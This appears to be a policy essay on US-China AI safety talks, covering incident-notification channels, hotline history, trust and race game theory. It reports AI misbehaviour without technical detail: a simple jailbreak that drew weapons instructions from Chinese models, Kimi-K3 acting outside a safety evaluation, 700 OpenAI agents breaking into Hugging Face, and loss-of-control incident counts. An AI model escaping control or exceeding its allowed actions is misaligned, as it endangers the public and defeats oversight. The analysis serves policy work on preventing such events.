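The larger difference is between companies. American labs commonly publish the results of dangerous-capability tests along with their models. According to The Economist, the documents that came with DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 left out safeguards that are common in American labs. In late 2025 Colville's team tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with an old and very simple jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Within about five minutes they had instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. OpenAI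 had fixed the same weakness long before. Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, found that some models took up to seven hours to jailbreak. DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

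This is evidence about misuse. Whether a model will explain how to make explosives doesn't show whether it would resist being shut down. But weak safeguards do suggest that a company gives little time to safety of any kind, and a lab that neglects misuse, the easier problem, is unlikely to be working hard on loss of control.

Open weights bear on loss of control more directly. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The scientists at Ditchley Park wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies, which nobody can do once a developer has published the weights. Colville thinks Beijing will not reverse course, because open-source AI has been part of its strategy since 2021 and Xi promised more of it in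 November 2025. A government that feared losing control most of all would be very uncomfortable with this policy.

The companies' record has more charitable explanations. The Economist suggests that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to pose an existential threat, or that the labs lack the time and money for testing. The first explanation became less plausible after Moonshot's Kimi-K3 acted outside the scope of a safety evaluation in the summer of 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on the hard problems of alignment and security. If Chorzempa is right, a Chinese executive could fully believe in the danger and still do very little about it.

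Official priorities also favor rapid development. Party policy advisers often say that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and the central government wants AI to reach 70 percent of China's economy and society within two years. Colville fears that provincial officials will chase growth targets and neglect safety rules, as many did with environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s. An early example may be Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan.

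The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced a shift in the balance between growth and control in Chinese AI policy. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Chinese leaders felt behind and gave their companies regulatory flexibility to catch up. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the leaders were more confident and promised to create and improve AI laws, though they also pressed local governments to deploy AI faster. If the pattern holds, Chinese experts who fear loss of control will have their best chance of getting binding rules when the leadership feels confident about China's progress in AI.

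The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, especially for the companies, which train the models. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the talks. Scientists can usefully compare research as long as they are worried themselves. An agreement to restrain frontier development needs a Chinese state willing to hold back its own developers. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren went to China largely to persuade people, which is more worth doing if people there are not yet worried enough. The most convincing evidence of concern would be a decision such as a regulator refusing to register a model that had failed a test of human control, or a Chinese lab withholding a model's weights because of its own test results.

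## Opening communication channels before a crisis

A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely can still want a warning if another country's AI system is operating out of control on its networks. That makes a communication channel easier to justify than an agreement on restraint. China's leaders would have to want to hear about accidents and be willing to report their own, but they would not have to slow down any Chinese developer. Critics reply that Washington has been setting up emergency lines with Beijing since 1998, and that Beijing has mostly ignored them during crises.

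### Why the channel has to come first

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, explains how an accident could turn into a security crisis. An AI system might give a false warning or carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. The other government would see the effects but not the cause, and because it distrusts its rival, it would assume the act was deliberate. It might have very little time to find out otherwise before deciding whether to retaliate.

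Something like this may already have nearly happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, retells a CNN story about an incident in spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. US special operations intelligence staff used an AI chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN had four sources for the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

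The episode shows how an AI error could lead to a clash between two nuclear powers, but a hotline would not have prevented this one. The Americans didn't know they were making a mistake, so they had nothing to report, and they would have been unlikely to ask Beijing about a ship they hoped to surprise. The hotline would have become useful an hour or two later, if the troops had boarded the ship and found no weapons parts.

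The US and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had a Defense Telephone Link since 2008. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at IAPS, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh argue that these lines are too slow for AI incidents, lack technical experts and agreed procedures, and are too easily caught up in political quarrels. The complaint about speed is hard to dispute, since either side must request a call on the Defense Telephone Link at least 48 hours in advance, and the other side then has 24 hours to respond. The complaint about expertise also seems right, because an officer who can interpret a report of a collision at sea may not know whether an AI agent copying itself between data centres is an emergency.

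New hotlines take a long time to negotiate. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that American defence officials proposed a telephone link to the Chinese military in the early 2000s and got an agreement in February 2008. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells a story from Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador at the time, whose embassy gave its urgent messages to a telegraph runner and could only pray that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

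A quick call doesn't help much in a crisis if the people on it misunderstand each other. This limits how far leaders can rely on improvising, even though Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and their ministers presumably know how to reach each other. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) describes an unofficial exercise in which American and Chinese experts acted out a crisis over a US reconnaissance aircraft shot down during a Chinese live-fire drill. The organisers told the Chinese team that the shooting was an accident, but did not tell the Americans. The Chinese players assumed the Americans already knew, so they didn't mention it in their first call. The Americans took the lack of detail for concealment and began to wonder whether the shooting had been deliberate. The Chinese team explained only when the Americans asked directly. A standard form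 with a line for whether the act was intended would have cleared this up at once, but the two sides would have needed to agree on the form beforehand.

### Hotlines, notifications and dialogues

"Hotline" is now used loosely for several arrangements that can fail in different ways. A hotline in the strict sense lets leaders or senior officials talk to each other in an emergency, and it works only if the person who answers has the authority to say something useful. Incident notification means quickly telling the other government about a dangerous AI event, using a format and contacts agreed beforehand. The receiving government can get much of the benefit without replying. A standing dialogue is far too slow for an emergency, but its regular meetings let officials work out definitions and procedures and review past incidents.

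Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, made an early case for an AI hotline in June 2024, soon after the Geneva talks. The hotline could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl imagined China discovering that an AI system in a third country was accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, leaving the US and Chinese governments only minutes to act together.

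Ruhl also proposed an agreement modelled on the US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which covered accidents with nuclear weapons and advance warning of planned missile launches. The AI version might cover accidents, large training runs and new military AI systems. This would require much more of both governments, because they would have to disclose companies' plans for training runs as well as accidents that the other side may have noticed anyway. Elmgren and Koh later left notices about training runs out of their own proposal.

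### The two IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh published their outline shortly after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't count. Their examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a frontier model's weights by criminals, and a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries.

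Elmgren and Koh outline one possible arrangement for sending an American warning to China. The developer would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with frontier AI companies. CAISI would establish the technical details of what had happened. The State Department, which already hosts the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, would then notify China's foreign ministry. Technical staff at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, would assess the warning. Elmgren and Koh also consider making CAC the main Chinese host, so that warnings reach the experts sooner.

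The notice would contain only technical facts about the incident. Elmgren and Koh rule out statements about who was responsible, intelligence exchange and arguments about AI policy. They would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. Taking part would be voluntary, and neither government would make enforceable commitments. Both would fill in a common template, which could build on existing incident databases and an OECD reporting framework.

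A three-tier framework would determine when and how to use the channel. Elmgren and Koh draw on distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one, so the tiers presumably run from routine exchanges to emergencies. The routine exchanges matter a good deal because they would keep the channel "operationally warm": staff would know their counterparts and would find out before an emergency if a contact had stopped working.

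Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents, so a government might never receive the warning it is supposed to pass on. They would open the channel anyway, because waiting for those systems to mature could take too long. That seems reasonable, but at first the channel would depend heavily on a few companies choosing to alert the government promptly. Xiao calls the broader problem an "expertise-authority gap": the people who understand frontier AI mostly work at companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis.

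In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a larger structure with room for notification inside it. Their dialogue would have four functions:

1. Developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic AI governance.
3. Establishing procedures for incident notification.
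4. Consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group would oversee the work, with subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry. Industry belongs in the subgroups because companies will usually be the first to know about an incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identified the private sector's absence as a gap in the US government's own proposal that month.

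The two IAPS papers differ on the military's role. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the notification channel, because military contacts break down more easily when relations sour. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with both military and non-military subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world. Including the military makes sense because the armed forces would have to explain a malfunctioning drone in the South China Sea. But it also exposes more of the dialogue to the quarrels that the civilian channel is supposed to avoid.

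### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

Lim and Kok describe the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as an autonomous swarm of 700. If the IAPS notification channel had already existed, would American officials have used it?

The incident might not have qualified. Nobody seems to have been in physical danger, and the known victims were companies that could organise their own response. An American official could have decided in good faith that this was not a danger to life or property calling for an urgent, large-scale response. But Chinese labs publish models on Hugging Face and Chinese developers download models from it, so any tampering there could have reached Chinese companies quickly. A sensible official would probably have sent at least a routine notice.

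If the threshold for notifying each other were very low, the two governments would exchange so many reports that their staff would soon stop reading them carefully. Huxiu cites a count by the British organisation CLTR of 306 loss-of-control incidents in July 2026 alone.

If the incident did qualify, OpenAI would tell CAISI, and the State Department would alert the Chinese foreign ministry and CAC. A useful first message might cover:

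- when the agents got out, and whether they were still active;
- what kinds of systems they had attacked;
- how a network operator could recognise them;
- that nobody at OpenAI or in the US government had ordered the attack;
- whom Chinese technical staff should contact with questions.

A later message could confirm that the agents had stopped and identify any files on the platform that people should avoid.

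American officials would leave out any unfixed security holes that the agents had exploited, since hackers could exploit them too. They would also withhold the model's weights, the details of its training, and any intelligence methods used to trace the agents. Some choices would be harder; for example, the signs that help a Chinese company spot the agents might also reveal how the agents got in. With little time to decide, officials would probably withhold too much.

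Elmgren and Koh presumably mean their template's rule against attribution to keep out accusations, but it would need an exception for senders who attribute an incident to their own side. When a government is trying to decide whether it is under attack, the most valuable thing it can learn is that the system belongs to an American company and that nobody sent it.

An admission of this kind could also be a lie, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack might blame a runaway agent. Chinese officials would have to compare the message with what they could see on their own networks, and might still be unsure. Prompt notification makes a misunderstanding less likely, but it can't rule one out.

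An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the same intrusion, which Xiao takes as a sign of how important international cooperation is when AI fails unexpectedly. The model's role is striking because the United States had put Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, on its trade blacklist. But anyone can download an open model without speaking to its makers. The incident shows that Chinese open models can be useful to American defenders, but it does little to show that the two governments need a channel.

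### Whether anyone in Beijing would answer

Carla Freeman and Alison McFarland, who both used to work on China at the US Institute of Peace, argued in January 2026 that American officials keep negotiating crisis lines with Beijing, which then rarely uses them. The record of these lines in their article and International Crisis Group's report is mostly discouraging.

| Year | Event | What happened when Americans tried to make contact |
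|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week later |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter jet collided | Chinese officials left most of the US embassy's calls unanswered for twelve hours |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized a US underwater drone | The crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages, then ignored them |
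| 2020 | Beijing feared a US attack before the presidential election | US defence officials used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure their counterparts |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the defence secretary's call |

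Elmgren and Koh cite most of these failures as reasons for a new channel, though they get one detail wrong. They write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 2001, but International Crisis Group found that neither side used the hotline that year. The unanswered calls came from the US embassy, so China was still unresponsive, but the hotline itself wasn't tested.

Ruhl also admits that China has a history of ignoring crisis tools, and argues that this may be "an even stronger reason" to build a culture of using them. This argument isn't convincing without explaining why Beijing would behave differently next time. Twenty-five years of American encouragement had not produced such a culture by the time of the balloon incident.

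The one clear success came in 2020, when Chinese officials thought that an American attack might be coming and so wanted to hear from Washington. Mark Milley, the top US general, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. In 2023 the Chinese side was embarrassed and angry rather than afraid of an attack, and its defence ministry complained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Chinese experts told International Crisis Group that Beijing would pick up the phone in a "real crisis". The evidence from 2020 gives that claim some support, but only for crises that Beijing itself considers real.

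Whether an AI channel would do better than existing crisis lines depends on why Chinese officials don't answer those lines. Freeman and McFarland think one reason is strategic. Beijing wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coasts, and it sees crisis lines as seatbelts for speeders, which encourage recklessness by making it safer. This applies less to AI, because a warning about a runaway agent doesn't make American patrols safer. A Chinese official could still argue that an incident line would make American labs feel freer to race ahead, but Chinese labs are racing too and would also benefit from the line.

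Freeman and McFarland also report that Chinese strategists see crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. Beijing could exploit an accident at an American AI company, mainly for the embarrassment it caused. But it would gain less from staying ignorant while the AI agents were still spreading, especially if they might reach Chinese networks.

The way the Chinese government makes decisions is a harder obstacle to overcome. Officials below the top leadership lack the authority to respond to a foreign government in a crisis, and speaking without authorization could expose them to charges of foreign influence. Even a request for a call on the Defense Telephone Link has to go through an intermediary office of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The same limits apply in a crisis involving AI. If the leadership takes two days to agree on a position,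 the other government will wait at least that long for an answer, even on a fast line.

Chinese officials may also believe that calling first amounts to accepting responsibility, according to International Crisis Group. That is a serious problem for a scheme in which each side reports its own accidents. The channel would probably work better for American warnings to China than for Chinese warnings to the United States. American warnings alone would still be useful, because they could stop Beijing from mistaking an American accident for an attack. But the arrangement would be hard to defend in Congress if Washington kept reporting its failures and heard little back.

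### The maritime agreement as a model

Godek and Elmgren want their dialogue to draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces have met almost every year since 1998 to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular and narrow in scope, and both sides find them useful.

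The agreement has lasted, and some experts credit it and related rules with making encounters between the two militaries more professional. But keeping its scope narrow was very difficult. American officers wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could pass each other safely, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss why the Americans were there at all. In 2005 the two sides created a separate forum for policy disputes, but they kept arguing over the agenda. A meeting scheduled for December 2020 fell through because of such an argument, and the head of US Indo-Pacific Command publicly accused China of not honouring its agreements.

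On 5 August 2022, China's foreign ministry responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling the maritime agreement's meetings and two other sets of military talks. The two sides did not meet under the agreement again until April 2024. So when the risk of an accident around Taiwan was unusually high, Beijing shut down the mechanism that Godek and Elmgren take as their model.

The maritime talks are still a reasonable model for the slower parts of the dialogue. Officials can write definitions and design a notification form during calm years, and the form will still exist if one side cancels the next meeting. Post-incident review is more vulnerable, because an AI incident serious enough to need a joint review might also cause Beijing to leave the talks.

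### What civilian hosts and routine use can fix

Putting civilian agencies in charge should help somewhat, because military talks are an obvious choice for Beijing to cancel when Washington angers it. But in August 2022 China also suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking and other civilian matters. On a subject closer to AI, China suspended its participation in a joint working group on cybersecurity in 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged military ties. Elmgren and Koh concede that no channel between the two countries is immune to political shocks.

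CAC, the Chinese host suggested by Elmgren and Koh, is also less neutral than "civilian" might imply. It has the technical staff and is close to the top leadership, which could speed up decisions. But it is both a state agency and a Party organ, and they recommend that it take part only under its state identity. That may make the arrangement easier to present to Americans, but CAC would still be responsible for policing political content on the Chinese internet.

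Routine use would do more to make the channel reliable. If Chinese leaders approved the format and the contacts in advance, a technical official could receive a notice without asking permission each time. The two militaries increased their calls on the Defense Telephone Link from two in 2017 to seven in 2020, the year of its one well-known success. This is too little evidence to show that more frequent use caused the success, especially because the militaries again stopped talking in 2022.

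Routine contact also gives Beijing meetings it can cancel to send a signal. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, described cancelling or delaying meetings as "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". Suspending an AI channel would send a stronger signal if the channel had become a valued part of the relationship. The dull, low-level exchange that Elmgren and Koh have in mind is therefore probably safer than a channel that presidents announce at summits.

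The most promising fix is a channel that doesn't require an answer. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based line, on which an official could acknowledge receiving a message without formally replying. This fits the Chinese system much better than a phone call does. It also suits incident notification, since an American warning about a runaway agent could help Chinese network operators even if their government stayed silent for a week. Someone would still have to read the message and pass it to those operators. If the runaway agent were Chinese, American officials would need more information than an acknowledgement provides.

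The hotline that the United States and China set up in 2016 for cybercrime and related issues is perhaps the closest precedent for an AI line. Freeman and McFarland mention it but give no examples of anyone using it. We would learn more about how an AI line would likely fare from that hotline's record than from another account of the events of 1999.

Unofficial contacts may be as important as any official channel. The reassurance in 2020 worked partly because people in Track II talks had told the Pentagon how worried the Chinese side was. Freeman and McFarland want Washington to support such contacts because they are harder to suspend than official ones. They also recommend quiet, regular meetings between designated officials. The 2020 episode is good evidence for engagement in general, and it suggests that the scientists' meetings could help in a crisis whether or not governments adopt the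 scientists' red lines.

International Crisis Group was more pessimistic about new lines. It thought efforts to create them were unlikely to succeed or to help in a crisis, and preferred to improve the Defense Telephone Link, perhaps by halving the 48-hour notice and the 24-hour response time. Even then, the link would be far too slow for an AI incident that unfolds in minutes. The report didn't consider AI, and its main doubts were about calls that need a reply.

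The critics are right that Washington should not count on Beijing to answer. But if the channel fails, American officials will be in roughly the same position as without it, as long as they haven't let other preparations lapse. A voluntary exchange of technical notices could prevent a very bad mistake, which is enough to justify building the channel unless Washington has to make concessions to get it.

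### The incident line of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. Beijing had not said whether it would accept the idea by the next day, when *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) was published. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the system could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun wanted it to have designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

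Less than a week later, both governments announced that they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AI channel is listed separately from the military memorandum, which is close to what Elmgren and Koh had recommended. However, they had suggested that the State Department lead on the American side, and Bessent's Treasury has taken charge instead.

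Huxiu's article suggests that the cargo ship story may have pushed the governments into the agreement. CNN published the story on 18 September, the two sides met on the 20th, and the announcement followed on the 26th. But neither government has connected the events, and they had been planning to talk about AI since May. The runaway agents of July seem at least as likely a cause. Either cause would fit a pattern familiar to Freeman and McFarland, in which Beijing has often been willing to negotiate new lines of communication after a scare.

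The announcement left important questions open, and in late September Huxiu described the channel as still a concept, with no clear indication of who would handle it in Beijing. The two sides had not settled who would judge whether an incident seriously threatened national security, or whether each could set its own threshold for reporting. China was insisting on reciprocity so that neither side could define the terms alone. Steve Kelly had travelled to China in April to discuss loss of control. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), he and two colleagues noted that the September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and argued for regular contact.

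Little seems to have changed by December. On 10 November Bessent still described the incident line as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent's account of the meeting the next day, as AsiaOne reported it, did not mention the incident line.

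By early December, neither government appeared to have named the people who would answer, published a format for alerts or announced that the line was working. There is no public sign that the two governments have exchanged test messages yet, as the United States and the Soviet Union did every hour on their Cold War hotline.

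## Engaging without trusting

A warning about a runaway AI agent is useful even to a government that distrusts the sender. Most other goals of AI safety talks seem to require more goodwill, and some critics think China has used up any it was owed. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made this case in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), published seven weeks before the Geneva talks. They mostly cite the results of US cooperation with Beijing on other subjects.

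### The record of cooperation

Their clearest example is a nuclear reactor deal. In 2006 China signed a technology agreement that put the AP1000, a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse, at the core of its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, while Westinghouse was working in China, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical, design and personal data from the company. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor to Westinghouse.

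De la Bruyère and Picarsic also think that COVID-19 probably came from a Chinese laboratory that American cooperation money had helped to fund. The origin of the virus is still disputed, but their other complaint, that Beijing refused to share critical information in the earliest stages of the outbreak, doesn't depend on it. On climate, they contrast China's many pledges with its record construction of coal plants. This example is weaker, because they don't name a pledge that building the plants broke. Their North Korea example is stronger. Beijing has insisted since 2006 that it abides by UN sanctions, including ones it voted for, yet in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping sanctioned petroleum reach North Korea.

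They expect Beijing to do the same with AI by signing agreements that make the United States less competitive, breaking them, and then demanding further concessions in return for complying in future. They conclude that China should have to earn cooperation, which is a milder position than refusing to talk.

They don't discuss the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, though it is probably the closest precedent for a pledge about AI, since it covered digital conduct that is easy to hide. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American threat of sanctions seemed to have produced the deal. A year after the agreement, the Council found that the issue had become much less contentious, despite warranted scepticism at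 the start.

Assessments were harsher by 2018, but they still differed. The US Trade Representative accused China of violating the 2015 agreement, while the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that drew on work with American and German counterparts, concluded that China was not keeping its commitments. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, but added that its ambiguous terms made breaches hard to demonstrate. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, quoted in Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, answered "We think they are" when asked whether China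 was in violation, but said the number of attacks had dropped dramatically.

The fall in known attacks may partly reflect hackers getting better at hiding. But the pledge, backed by sanctions, most likely reduced the theft for a while without ending it. That is a better result than de la Bruyère and Picarsic's account would suggest. An agreement to hold back superintelligence would have to work much better, because a single large breach could defeat its purpose.

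The Westinghouse deal involved a deliberate transfer of technology, in addition to the theft. If the laboratory story is true, the pandemic involved joint research. The climate pledges, the sanctions and the hacking agreement all involved relying on a promise. A safety dialogue that transfers no technology and asks for no promises would avoid both kinds of loss, though the dual-use problem makes it harder than it sounds to avoid transferring technology.

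Defenders of engagement should worry most that Beijing withheld information about the pandemic outbreak, because a two-way incident line depends on Beijing promptly reporting its own accidents.

### Three things people mean by trust

The defenders mostly reply that talks don't need trust. R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks take place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), "Trust is unrealistic, but mutual visibility can be achieved."

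This reply is easier to judge if we separate three things that people in the debate tend to conflate. Suppose a Chinese official tells an American official that Chinese labs test every new model for attempts to evade human control.

- Trust in intentions means believing that the official is sincere, and that the labs will still run the tests when a test would delay an important release.
- Confidence in the other side's understanding means believing that the official's colleagues know how such a test works, what it can miss and why it matters.
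- Verification of conduct means having evidence that the labs ran the tests, without relying on the official's word.

A government can have any one of these without the others. An engineer may understand a danger but work for a boss who ignores it. An inspector may confirm that a lab ran a test even if nobody there understood it.

The bad-faith cases give Americans good reason to discount Chinese promises, but they are very weak evidence of whether Chinese experts understand AI risk. The Westinghouse case, if anything, shows how quickly Chinese engineers can master a difficult technology. The bad-faith cases also make verification more valuable, since a partner who always kept promises wouldn't need to be checked.

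Some Chinese experts also accuse the American side of bad faith. Dong Ting of Tsinghua argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American safety terms such as "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, protecting some firms and making export controls look respectable. Thorbecke reports a similar warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. So a plan for talks that depends on Beijing trusting Washington is in as much trouble as one that depends on the reverse.

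### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan's proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) requires less trust than almost any other. It starts from the view that enforceable binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He argues that each government will make AI safer if it thinks its own security requires this, "regardless of what the other does", so the most important decisions will be made inside each country.

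Sheehan sees two purposes for talks. One is to help both countries get better at building AI safely, which matters more than getting them to adopt the same rules, because even the leading scientists don't yet know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful. Each country can learn from the other. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, while China has four years' experience of registering and testing models under detailed regulations that, in Sheehan's view, did not dramatically slow innovation.

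Dialogue is also meant to let each country see what its rival is doing. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none, and may use that to justify dropping their own. Sheehan doesn't expect an American official to believe a Chinese one who claims to take some risk "very seriously". But he writes that during a dialogue it often becomes very clear whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on guardrails. Americans can combine that impression with an analysis of China's interests to predict what it might do. In the terms above, the talks build confidence in understanding, but Sheehan acknowledges that they don't guarantee action.

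This deals well with the cases that involved promises. If China has promised nothing, it can't break its word, and Washington hasn't held anything back in exchange. This defense works less well for the Westinghouse case, because technical exchanges can still give away something useful.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim about self-interest. A country acting for its own reasons will guard against the harm it expects to suffer. A runaway Chinese model could do much of its damage in the United States, and vice versa, so each country will probably spend less on safety than it would if the two decided together. A country's leaders may also think the danger is remote. Sheehan accepts that parallel safety efforts might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus. MIRI's main goal is an agreement, so it can't use Sheehan's answer to the charge of bad faith.

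The government dialogue has so far looked more like Sheehan's proposal than MIRI's. In his November speech, Bessent described the exchanges on testing but also warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander had recommended the same approach in July, in a piece published by Brookings that called for a modest exchange of technical good practice, without negotiation, rather than anything like an arms-control deal (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

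Some former officials value talks for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Chow reports Chu's remarks as support for dialogue even for its own sake, which Edelman says nobody wants. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because both expect to learn something from the talks. That knowledge is worth having only if it could change what Washington does.

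### When information changes a decision

A small game shows when it could. Each country either races or takes care, for instance by delaying a model until it has passed safety tests. The table gives one country's payoffs. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | The other country takes care | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country takes care | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

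Each country would rather both be careful than both race, and its worst outcome is being careful while the other races. The key factor is how much a country gains by racing while the other is careful.

Suppose a country that races while the other takes care gets 3. Let *p* be the probability that the other country takes care. Care is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so care is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If Washington thinks the chance is 50 percent, care is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. If good information about Beijing raises its estimate to 80 percent, care is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it takes care.

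Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is greater than 4*p* even if the other country is certain to be careful. Each side should race whatever it believes about the other, so talking doesn't change what either should do.

Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 3 a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of engagement usually assume the prisoner's dilemma, though few say so. De la Bruyère and Picarsic go further and write that the Chinese Communist Party classifies AI as "zero sum". In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two sides could not both benefit even if both were careful.

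Many defenders have the trust dilemma in mind, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, uses this game explicitly. It gives each country a payoff of 10 if both show restraint, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for showing restraint alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other country will also show restraint is more than one in nine. The paper concludes that verification can be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

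That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning the race. A critic will ask why winning is worth so little if, as the paper assumes, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper answers that the same assumption makes the race terrible even for the leader. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, developers would be more likely to lose control of a system that improved so fast, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Someone who expects the United States to deter the attack and control the system will assign winning a much higher payoff, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

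Sheehan's phrase "regardless of what the other does" describes another game. Suppose being careful alone is worth 3 points instead of 0, because most of the benefit of care goes to the country that takes it, and racing alone is also worth 3. Care then beats racing by one point whatever the rival does. This is plausible for some precautions. For example, a lab that keeps its agents from breaking out of a test environment avoids a disaster of its own, however reckless its competitors are. In this case, talks are useful for spreading knowledge of how to be careful, and neither side needs reassurance. But Sheehan also wants talks to calm the race, which makes sense only if each side's care depends on what it expects from the other.

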